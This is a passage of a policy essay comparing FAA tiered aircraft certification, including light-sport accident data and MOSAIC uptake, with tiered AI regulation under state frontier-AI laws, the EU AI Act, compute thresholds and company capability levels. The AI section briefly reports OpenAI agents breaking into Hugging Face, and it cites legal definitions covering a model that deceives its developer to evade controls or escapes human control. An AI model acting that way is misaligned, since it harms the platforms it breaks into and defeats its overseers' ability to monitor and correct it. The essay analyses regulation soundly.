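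The gap nearly disappears when light-sport airplanes are compared with another common trainer. Ron Wanttaja, an engineer who has tracked accidents in experimental aircraft for decades, examined 417 accidents in factory-built light-sport airplanes from 2005 to 2021 for Kitplanes' *Special Light Sport Airplane Accidents*. Light-sport airplanes at first had more accidents per registered aircraft than the Cessna 152, but the difference shrank as the light-sport fleet grew. Wanttaja estimated that the light-sport airplanes also flew more hours, and he judged the two about equally safe. The comparison is rough because his hours for the Cessna came from a survey average for all piston aircraft.

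Wanttaja found one difference that could reflect certification. Mechanical failures outside the engine caused more than twice as large a share of light-sport accidents as of Cessna accidents. The light-sport airplanes that crashed had flown an average of 350 hours, compared with 10,300 for the Cessna 152s, so wear probably doesn't explain the difference. Wanttaja points to how new the designs were. Cessna had about 40 years to fix problems with the 152, with the help of 21 FAA airworthiness directives, while almost 60 manufacturers built the light-sport airplanes in his sample.

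A smaller share of accidents involving engine power loss partly offset this. Loss of engine power, including from running out of fuel, caused 19 percent of the light-sport accidents and 27 percent of the Cessna 152 accidents. AOPA found mechanical failures in nine of 101 light-sport training accidents, about half the usual proportion.

The large number of new models may make flying less safe. A tier that makes approval cheap attracts many small manufacturers, so pilots, instructors and mechanics have less experience with each design. Better engineering standards would not solve this problem, though training on each model might reduce it.

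### Aircraft that never had to meet the standards

One way to test whether industry standards prevent accidents is to look at similar aircraft that never had to meet them. Such a group exists because, until the January 31, 2008 deadline for registering heavy ultralights, owners could get an experimental light-sport certificate for almost any previously unregistered aircraft within the category's limits, without showing that it complied with an ASTM standard. Owners registered ultralights this way, and also some ordinary home-built airplanes.

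These "grandfathered" aircraft, as Wanttaja calls them in *Light Sport Accidents*, made up more than 70 percent of experimental light-sport aircraft in 2022. He found that experimental light-sport aircraft had fewer accidents per registered aircraft than either factory-built light-sport or amateur-built aircraft. But factory-built light-sport aircraft fly more than twice as many hours a year as experimental ones, and after adjusting for that, he found that the two groups had similar accident rates per hour flown.

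The grandfathered aircraft did not do clearly worse, as they should have if compliance with the standards strongly affected the total number of accidents. This suggests that how pilots handle an aircraft matters more to the overall rate than the standard it meets. But the comparison is imperfect because many of the grandfathered aircraft had already flown for years as ultralights, so they were past the risky first flights and their pilots knew them. They are also slow. Wanttaja adds that owners of experimental aircraft often don't report accidents in which nobody is hurt.

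Fatal accidents are harder to leave unreported, and the experimental aircraft look worse on these. In Mills and DeJohn's data, experimental aircraft had an overall accident rate 20 percent higher than factory-built aircraft and a fatal accident rate 58 percent higher. The factory-built group had only 13 fatal accidents, so chance could explain the second difference. The experimental group also includes kits based on designs that do meet the standards. The data therefore don't show whether the standards prevent deaths.

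Accident rates may be unable to settle whether manufacturers' declarations are reliable. If the FAA is right that design or manufacturing faults played a part in only 12 of the 96 fatal accidents, eliminating every such fault would have prevented at most an eighth of them. The pooled rate would have fallen from 2.7 to about 2.3, while twice as many fatal faults would have raised it to only about 3.0. Both figures are within the range that chance allows, so a similar overall rate is weak evidence that the declarations are reliable.

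### Whether the record justified MOSAIC

In its 2023 proposal, the FAA cited the accident record to support widening the light-sport category. In 2004, it had expected the category's fatal accident rate to fall between those of amateur-built and type-certificated aircraft, because its certification requirements were also between theirs in strictness. The agency compared data from 2011 onwards for light-sport airplanes and for airplanes in the other two groups that had one piston engine and fixed landing gear. It reported that the light-sport rate was between the other two.

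This comparison is better matched than most of the others because it leaves out jets, trikes and airplanes with retractable gear. The ranking is plausible, but the proposal's text gives only the order of the three groups and leaves the rates in a separate docket file. The light-sport rate is in the middle, so it could be close to that of type-certificated airplanes or nearly as high as that of amateur-built ones.

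The FAA also concluded that the ranking validated the 2004 certification requirements. The ranking alone does not show this, because pilots, training and typical flights differ between the three groups, and any of these differences could produce the same order.

The FAA sets a stricter test in its safety report, where it says it wants the light-sport system to achieve a fatal accident rate no higher than that of other personal aviation, without FAA design approval or production oversight. A rate above that of type-certificated airplanes could fail this test even though it counts as success under the 2023 one.

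Supporters cited the category's safety record when the final rule came out in July 2025. The FAA said this "solid safety record" showed the category could expand safely and, as quoted in AIN (2025), repeated that the record validated the earlier requirements. Doug Carr of the NBAA credited the rule to more than 20 years of safe operation. But AVweb's *Second Look* concluded that light-sport aircraft crash more often than standard ones, and Mills and DeJohn had urged caution in 2016 about letting sport pilots fly heavier and faster aircraft.

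The strongest argument for expanding the light-sport tier is that it could draw owners away from experimental aircraft, as the FAA hopes. If light-sport airplanes are safer than amateur-built ones, each owner who switches should face less risk for the same kind of flying, even if light-sport aircraft are less safe than type-certificated ones. The benefit may be shrinking, though, because experimental aircraft are improving. Their fatal accidents fell from 58 in 2013 to 40 in 2023, by the FAA's count. General Aviation News reported 29 fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft in the latest fiscal year.

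The accident record is much weaker evidence about the safety of the larger and faster aircraft that MOSAIC allows, because almost all of it comes from aircraft built to the 2004 limits. The 2023 proposal called its changes "modest expansions", and the final rule set a higher stall-speed limit than proposed. Past light-sport accidents cannot show how safe these larger and faster airplanes will be when manufacturers approve their own designs.

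### Too little flying to judge the newest rules

General aviation as a whole is getting safer, so the standard for judging the light-sport tier is rising. AOPA's Air Safety Institute put the fatal accident rate at 0.57 in 2024, down from 0.65 in 2023, as AIN reported. For noncommercial airplanes alone, it was 0.64. The FAA's estimate for fiscal 2024, which ended that September, was higher, at 0.68. The FAA counted 195 fatal accidents and AOPA 164, so the two series are not interchangeable. The FAA reported 0.61 for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a partnership between the FAA and industry, estimated 0.52 up to August 24 (GAJSC (2026)).

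Light-sport aircraft account for too little of this flying to have driven the improvement. The figures also don't separate out airplanes certified under Amendment 64, the 2016 rewrite of part 23, and there are probably too few of those to yield a meaningful rate. Estimating a fatal accident rate to within about 50 percent takes roughly 15 fatal accidents. At 0.64 per 100,000 hours, it would take about 2.4 million hours of flying to reach that number, slightly more than the whole factory-built light-sport fleet logged in the 11 years from 2013 to 2023.

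MOSAIC's aircraft certification rules took effect only in July 2026. If the aircraft certified under them match the older light-sport fleet's rate of 2.7, researchers will need about 580,000 flight hours to measure it that precisely. A fleet as active as the entire light-sport category in 2022 would take two and a half years to fly that many hours. The FAA could learn about design faults sooner by publishing its audit results and tracking nonfatal structural and control failures.

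## How many manufacturers and pilots used the new tiers

Manufacturers and pilots have used the light-sport tier steadily, but far less than the FAA expected. BasicMed attracted tens of thousands of pilots within a few years, and the recreational pilot certificate attracted almost none. These numbers indicate whether people found a tier worth entering, but they are not evidence of safety, because people may also choose a tier because its checks are too light.

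### Growth of the light-sport fleet

The FAA's safety report estimates how many factory-built light-sport aircraft were on the US registry in each fiscal year:

| Year | Fleet | Year | Fleet | Year | Fleet | Year | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 250 | 2010 | 1,900 | 2015 | 2,680 | 2020 | 3,094 |
| 2006 | 500 | 2011 | 2,100 | 2016 | 2,830 | 2021 | 3,124 |
| 2007 | 1,000 | 2012 | 2,230 | 2017 | 2,955 | 2022 | 3,219 |
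| 2008 | 1,500 | 2013 | 2,325 | 2018 | 2,915 | 2023 | 3,401 |
| 2009 | 1,700 | 2014 | 2,500 | 2019 | 3,045 | 2024 | 3,654 |

The fleet grew by 500 aircraft a year in 2007 and 2008, then by 200 or fewer every year until 2024, when it grew by 253. The FAA attributes the 2018 dip to registry corrections, cancelled registrations and aircraft that owners moved to experimental certificates.

The FAA counted 62 active manufacturers in 2017, 48 in 2019 and 59 in 2024, about half of them foreign. It counts a manufacturer as active if it is currently producing several aircraft for use in the United States. The growth in 2024 averaged about four aircraft per active manufacturer, so many companies have entered the tier but few can be selling many aircraft in it. One exception is Van's Aircraft, which in mid-2026 was producing a factory-built RV-12iS about every four days, or roughly 90 a year, according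 to Kitplanes.

In its 2023 proposal, the FAA gave a much higher figure of 5,321 aircraft "designed and manufactured under the 2004 final rule" by January 2023. The fleet count excludes aircraft that owners later moved to experimental certificates and aircraft that have left the registry, which explains at least part of the gap. The higher figure may also include kits. The gap is widest for powered parachutes, with 456 in the proposal and no more than 127 in the fleet count. But the fleet count has more gliders than the proposal, so the FAA probably also classified some aircraft differently. The fleet count better measures how many people currently use the tier, while the proposal's figure is closer to total production.

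The aircraft are also flying more. The FAA's annual forecast, FAA (2026), estimates light-sport flying at 438,000 hours in 2024, up from 187,000 in 2016. Hours more than doubled while the fleet grew by 29 percent. The 2024 figure makes it less likely that the sharp rise in estimated hours in 2023 was a survey error. Flight schools may explain much of the increase, since Kitplanes reports that they account for almost all the demand for the RV-12iS.

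### What the FAA forecast in 2004

The FAA's *Certification of Airmen for the Operation of Light-Sport Aircraft* (2007) gives the agency's estimates of what the 2004 rule would produce in its first ten years. The table compares those estimates with the closest available counts.

| | FAA's ten-year estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| New factory-built aircraft | About 9,200 | 2,500 on the registry in 2014 |
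| Existing aircraft brought into the system | 15,300 | About 4,000 active in 2010 |
| Pilots and instructors | 28,400 | 5,889 sport pilots in 2016 |
| People certified to inspect light-sport aircraft | 19,200 | About 10,000 in 2023 |
| People certified to maintain them | 3,960 | About 1,500 in 2023 |

When the FAA proposed the rule, it expected 9,000 new aircraft of all kinds in ten years, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. By the time the rule was final, it had raised its estimate to 13,100, about 70 percent of them factory-built. The FAA reached this figure by assuming one new aircraft for each new pilot and instructor. That was bound to be too high, because many pilots rent, share or buy used aircraft.

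The shortfall in existing aircraft matters more for oversight, because the 2004 rule was partly meant to bring heavy ultralights into the system. General Aviation News reported 4,000 converted ultralights, about a quarter of what the FAA expected. That count came from an FAA survey of aircraft that had flown that year, so the number registered was probably higher. The figures don't show whether the other owners stopped flying, kept flying without certificates, or had never been as numerous as the FAA thought.

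The number of sport pilots, about 7,000 in 2023, understates how many people use the tier, because private pilots can fly under sport pilot rules without telling the FAA. The 10,000 people certified to inspect light-sport aircraft outnumber the sport pilots, which suggests that many owners hold a higher pilot certificate. Still, the 2023 count is far below the 20,800 light-sport pilot ratings projected by 2015 in Plane & Pilot's *July-Aug 2004 On The Radar* (2004).

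The FAA later cut its forecasts sharply. Around 2010 it expected sales of 800 light-sport aircraft a year through 2013 and about 335 a year after that, according to FLYING Magazine. By 2012 its forecast implied about 183 new factory-built aircraft a year. A General Aviation News columnist called that questionable because the industry had always produced more. The fleet's net growth stayed below 183 a year until 2024, but production exceeded net growth because some aircraft left the registry. In its 2026 forecast, the FAA expects the active fleet to grow from 3,088 in 2024 to about 5,760 in 2046, or about 120 a year. The fleet grew at the same pace from 2012 to 2024, so the FAA does not seem to expect MOSAIC to cause a boom.

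### The recreational certificate and the primary category

The FAA created the recreational pilot certificate in 1989 as a cheaper alternative to the private certificate. Plane & Pilot reported that 310 people held one in 2003, compared with 241,045 who held only a private certificate. The number of recreational pilots fell to 212 in 2010 and 54 in 2025, and the FAA forecasts that there will be none by 2046.

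Few pilots chose the recreational certificate, probably because it saves only ten hours of training compared with a private pilot certificate, originally required the same medical certificate, and has much tighter limits on passengers, distance and night flying. When the FAA wrote the sport pilot rules, commenters pointed out that recreational pilots had to train more than sport pilots but would have less access to the airspace around busy airports. The FAA agreed and gave both groups the same access, but the number of recreational pilots kept falling. The recreational certificate had attracted almost nobody in its first 14 years, before the sport certificate existed, so competition between the two cannot explain its original failure.

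The primary category, which dates from 1992, was a similar attempt to make approval easier for simple personal aircraft, but few manufacturers used it. Manufacturers still needed a type certificate, which the later light-sport category did not require. The number of primary-category aircraft is hard to establish because the FAA's annual forecast does not count them separately.

### Rapid uptake of BasicMed

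BasicMed grew much faster than any of these tiers. More than 15,000 pilots qualified in its first 100 days, according to AOPA's *BasicMed*. That is about twice the number who hold a sport pilot certificate two decades after it was introduced. The total passed 66,000 by mid-2021, according to AOPA's *BasicMed report*, and 90,000 by September 2025, according to General Aviation News' *BasicMed*.

These totals include everyone who has ever qualified, so they overstate current use. In April 2026 the FAA estimated that about 50,000 people submit BasicMed information, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarizes federal notices. The estimate covers only people who submit information, and some BasicMed pilots may not have to submit any in a given year.

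Switching to BasicMed requires very little of an existing pilot and takes away few privileges that most private pilots use. The sport certificate also seems to have appealed largely to people who already flew. AVweb's *U.S. Pilot Numbers Dip Below 600,000* reported that sport certificate holders were 52.9 years old on average, and that the certificate mainly kept older pilots flying instead of attracting new ones.

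Whether BasicMed led to more flying is less clear. The FAA concluded that it had not, because flight hours grew at the same rate before and after it began. AOPA replied, according to AVweb, that the number of people with a private or student certificate had risen 30 percent since 2016, from 584,000 to nearly 757,000. But in 2016 the FAA stopped putting expiry dates on new student certificates, so people who give up training now stay in the count. According to the commentary to the FAA's forecast, FAA (2026), this change raised the number of student pilots from 128,501 in 2016 to 370,286 in 2025. The number of private pilots rose by only about 3 percent between 2016 and 2023. AOPA's figure is therefore weak evidence that BasicMed increased flying.

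### Liability, prices and a shrinking market

A tier can fail to attract users for reasons unrelated to its rules. Product liability is one common explanation for the decline of small-aircraft manufacturing. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston airplanes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most suits against manufacturers over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production.

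Liability may have discouraged manufacturers from using the primary category, which began two years before the act. Liability is a poor explanation for the low use of the recreational certificate, since the pilots who choose that certificate don't bear manufacturers' liability. The act also gave light-sport manufacturers little help at first, because their earliest aircraft, from 2005, did not reach the act's 18-year threshold until 2023. These companies entered the market anyway, although liability costs may have raised their prices.

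The number of US pilots also fell, from 814,667 in 1980 to 612,274 in 2001, according to Infoplease's *Active Pilot Certificates Held*. This would have reduced demand for any new certificate, but it cannot explain why there was only about one recreational certificate for every 800 private ones. The sport certificate did better in a similar market. Between 2010 and 2020 the number of sport pilots rose by 80 percent, while the number of private pilots fell by 20 percent.

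The economy and prices probably matter more for aircraft sales. The light-sport fleet grew by 500 aircraft in fiscal 2008 but by only 200 in fiscal 2009, during the financial crisis. Growth stayed low through the recovery, so the recession can explain only part of the slowdown. The FAA expects the number of piston airplanes to fall because of rising ownership costs, unfavourable pilot demographics and cheaper recreational alternatives. Even in the light-sport category, a new RV-12iS equipped for flying in cloud starts at $246,200.

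### Designs and retrofits under Amendment 64

Use of the 2016 rewrite of part 23 is harder to measure, because for years the FAA could not reliably identify all the projects under it. Genster's briefing includes an FAA count from June 2021, about four years after the agency began reviewing applications under the new rules:

| Type of approval | Complete | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| New type certificates | 0 | 13 |
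| Amended type certificates, for changes to a manufacturer's existing design | 3 | 9 |

The FAA warned that these numbers were probably undercounts, since its field offices can handle projects without telling headquarters. Designing an airplane takes years under any rules, and the pandemic disrupted work during this period. Europe adopted similar rules in March 2017 and did slightly better. Its regulator certified the two-seat Elixir in March 2020, three years after the rules came out, and the Bristell B23 about half a year later, in October. The briefing gives no application dates, so it doesn't show how long each review took. In the United States, GAO found delays in the first reviews but published no average duration.

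For projects under Amendment 64, the FAA accepts the wording of the old detailed rules as a means of compliance in place of industry standards, except for loss of control, flight in icing and new technology. The European regulator reported that applicants' familiarity with the old rules still influenced which method they chose. Counting projects therefore overstates how far manufacturers have moved to industry standards.

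Modifications to existing airplanes may matter more for safety than new designs. American manufacturers delivered 2,316 general aviation airplanes in 2025, including jets. Even if all of them had been piston airplanes for American owners, replacing the country's 138,000 piston airplanes at that rate would take about 60 years. More than a quarter of those airplanes were at least 60 years old in 2024.

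Manufacturers can get safety equipment approved for this fleet through supplemental type certificates, which cover changes to existing designs. A single certificate can apply to hundreds of models. In 2021 FAA field offices were handling many such projects under Amendment 64, including autopilots, electronic flight instruments and inflatable restraints. An industry committee credited the new rules with reducing the cost of safety equipment. But neither the FAA nor the committee said how many owners had installed any, so the briefing shows that equipment makers were interested but not that the fleet became safer.

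### The first months of MOSAIC

The number of sport pilots rose from 7,309 at the end of 2024 to 7,450 at the end of 2025. That gain of 141 was the smallest since 2019, but the new privileges had been in force for only ten weeks. The FAA forecasts a gain of 325 in 2026, about twice the usual number.

Having more sport pilots does not necessarily lead to more new aircraft. Aviation Week's *The FAA’s Mosaic Moves Are Showing Promise* notes that sport pilots can now fly existing models such as the Cessna 172, so a new pilot can rent or buy an old airplane instead of ordering a new light-sport one.

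The RV-12iS that Van's delivered to a flight school in July 2026 was the first aircraft to receive a certificate under part 22. It is an established design with additions that allow pilots to train in cloud, such as a second alternator, a heated airspeed probe and a backup air supply for the engine. JustHelicopters, a trade site, argued that the certificate gives the model financing options and resale value that an experimental aircraft cannot match. These commercial reasons to enter a stricter tier support the FAA's hope of drawing buyers away from experimental aircraft. Kitplanes found that competing trainers existed "mostly as announcements".

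AutoGyro's Cavalon gyroplane followed in November. Both the RV-12iS and the Cavalon were in production before the new rules, and the timetable favoured such aircraft. Manufacturers must give the FAA six months' notice of a new model, so a company that waited for the FAA to accept the standards on July 16 could not deliver one until mid-January 2027.

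## Tiers in AI law and company practice

AI oversight already has tiers, but no agency has combined them into a single system like the FAA's. Three US states sort AI models by training compute and their developers by revenue. The European Union sorts most AI systems by their use. AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level. They also reserve some models for vetted customers. A model can rank high on one of these scales and low on another.

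| Tier | Measure | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (California, New York, Illinois) | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts about each such model; report serious incidents | State agencies review the incident reports |
| Large frontier developer (same states) | Same, plus yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess catastrophic risks | State attorneys general can sue; Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
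| High-risk system (EU) | Use, such as hiring or policing | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Usually the provider before sale, and national authorities afterwards |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission |
| Company capability level | The company's own tests of dangerous abilities | Add safeguards before release, or during development | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |
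| Vetted user | Identity and purpose | Keep to the agreed uses | The company |

### Compute and revenue in three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York then amended its RAISE Act to match it closely, and Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The three laws share their main definitions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 in the legal database AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates,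 had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon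 of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of risks from models they use internally.

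| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
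| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |

The fines in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but can't be fined under these laws for failing to do so. Even for large developers the fines are modest, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for this tier. New York originally set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

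None of these laws requires a developer to get a model approved. The disclosure statement in the New York State Senate's bill text identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts, so it is closer to a registration than to an airworthiness certificate. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar statement.

The laws also leave the main technical decisions to the companies. A large developer has to define its own capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and it breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. The laws don't specify which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, or which safeguards would make it acceptable. A light-sport manufacturer, by contrast, has to meet standards the FAA has accepted.

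This arrangement turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, which strengthens enforcement. But it also gives companies a reason to promise little or to keep their promises vague. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### Use and compute in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems first by purpose. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in products that already need outside approval, such as lifts and medical devices, or if it is used for listed purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act has a lighter requirement that people be told they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face no new requirements.

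The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy and security. For most of the listed purposes, the provider assesses compliance itself and signs a declaration of conformity, much as a light-sport manufacturer does. An outside body assesses compliance for many of the regulated products. These duties have no track record yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late.

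Sorting systems by use works well when a system has one purpose. Software that ranks job applicants can do harm mainly by ranking them badly or unfairly, and the provider knows this before selling it. But the same general-purpose model can write a recipe or probe a company's network, so the Act regulates these models separately.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the three states.

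The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds that include its test results and number of business users, and can change the threshold without a new law. The American definitions are more rigid. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

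According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), parts of the EU Act, like the California and New York laws, mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. For the most capable models, all of these laws use training compute to determine which developers must assess risks.

### How a compute threshold ages

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the clearest evidence so far that this measure can miss capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as initial training, so it is comparable to the count in the state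 laws. On that count, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models in the legal sense.

The laws can still apply to Anthropic, because a single larger model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the company still needs a framework for those models, but the state laws don't require it to publish a transparency report for the smaller ones. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other developers' models of similar strength may exceed the threshold.

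Better training methods are the main reason that a fixed threshold loses its grip. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and reaching some level of capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a threefold improvement per year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took exactly 10²⁶ operations at the start:

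| Years later | Sixfold improvement a year | Threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years). At the threefold rate, the same fall takes about 25 months. On either estimate, the American threshold would therefore fail within its first year to cover a model as capable as the ones it was written for.

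The table probably overstates how quickly very small training runs catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Efficiency gains measured on the largest models may therefore not extend to the smallest. But progress could speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, which would make the threshold outdated sooner.

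According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company regarded 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than one that would burden only rivals.

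But a single cut to the threshold would soon be outdated. With a sixfold yearly improvement, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of about eight between the enactment of SB 53 in September 2025 and early December 2026. Dividing the threshold by ten would therefore do little more than restore the law's original reach.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. The compute threshold may not have been the only reason the incident fell outside regulation. Under SB 53, an incident that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts as critical only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic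 risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law without changing which events their developers have to report.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Developers keep building larger data centres, so more models exceed 10²⁶ operations whether or not they are near the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful. Those projections predate Anthropic's disclosure, and outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models used, so the true numbers may be lower. Still, by 2030 the law could cover many ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold every year to keep up with efficiency gains would bring in those dangerous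 models, but it would also bring in even more ordinary ones.

### The case for compute as a first filter

A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, an advantage that no capability test has. A law that applied only after a model had shown a dangerous ability would come too late to affect how the company trained the model or guarded it during training. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria because the developer only has to multiply a few figures it already has, and needs no panel of experts to interpret the result.

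Compute is harder for outsiders to verify. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and the three state laws don't require transparency reports to disclose it. A test pilot can measure a finished airplane's stall speed, but nobody can reliably work out a model's training compute by using the model. To check, a state would need records from the company or its data centre.

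A legislature should decide where to set such a filter by comparing the harm from setting it too low with the harm from setting it too high. Some developers of harmless models have to publish a few pages and perhaps run some tests if the threshold is too low, whereas a dangerous model gets no scrutiny from the state if it is too high. This favours a low threshold that triggers testing, with heavier duties only for models that the tests show to be dangerous. The EU's presumption is closer to this design than the American definitions are. The old weight limit on light-sport aircraft had no such second step.

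Compute cannot be the only trigger, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor a growing amount of computing to keep detecting models of a given capability. It estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of training a model of fixed capability by a factor of 7.8 a year. A hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in two years, which thousands of companies could afford.

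The revenue test measures whether a company can afford a compliance staff, not how dangerous its models are. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. New York at first used compute to identify large developers too, then adopted the revenue test in its amendments.

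Revenue is a rough measure even of resources. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet would be in the lighter tier, and would not have to publish a framework or face fines. This gap matters more each year because, as training costs fall, more small companies could build a model that would have worried the legislature in 2025.

### Capability levels that companies set

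A tier based on what a model can do would avoid these problems, and the largest AI companies already use one. In their safety frameworks, they list in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, according to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon.

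The Frontier Model Forum describes how a company might test for this. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the company compares the two groups' success rates. Such trials are slow, and small ones give uncertain results. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 40 succeed with it. The measured gain is 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 40, so the model might give novices almost no help or might triple their chances.

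The three leading frameworks differ in their levels and in what the levels trigger:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well.
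- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of control. When a model reaches one, the company strengthens security and has to make a case that the remaining risk is acceptable before general release.

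These levels track the danger much more closely than training compute does, but each company defines its own, so "High" at OpenAI does not correspond to any particular level at Google DeepMind. The company that built the model also runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Outside evaluators take part on terms the company sets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had found most informative.

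Assigning a level also gets harder as models improve. While a model that fails every dangerous task is easy to classify, once a model passes most of them the company has to judge how closely the tests resemble a real attack. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 in early 2026, but argued that the company's process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for the next generation.

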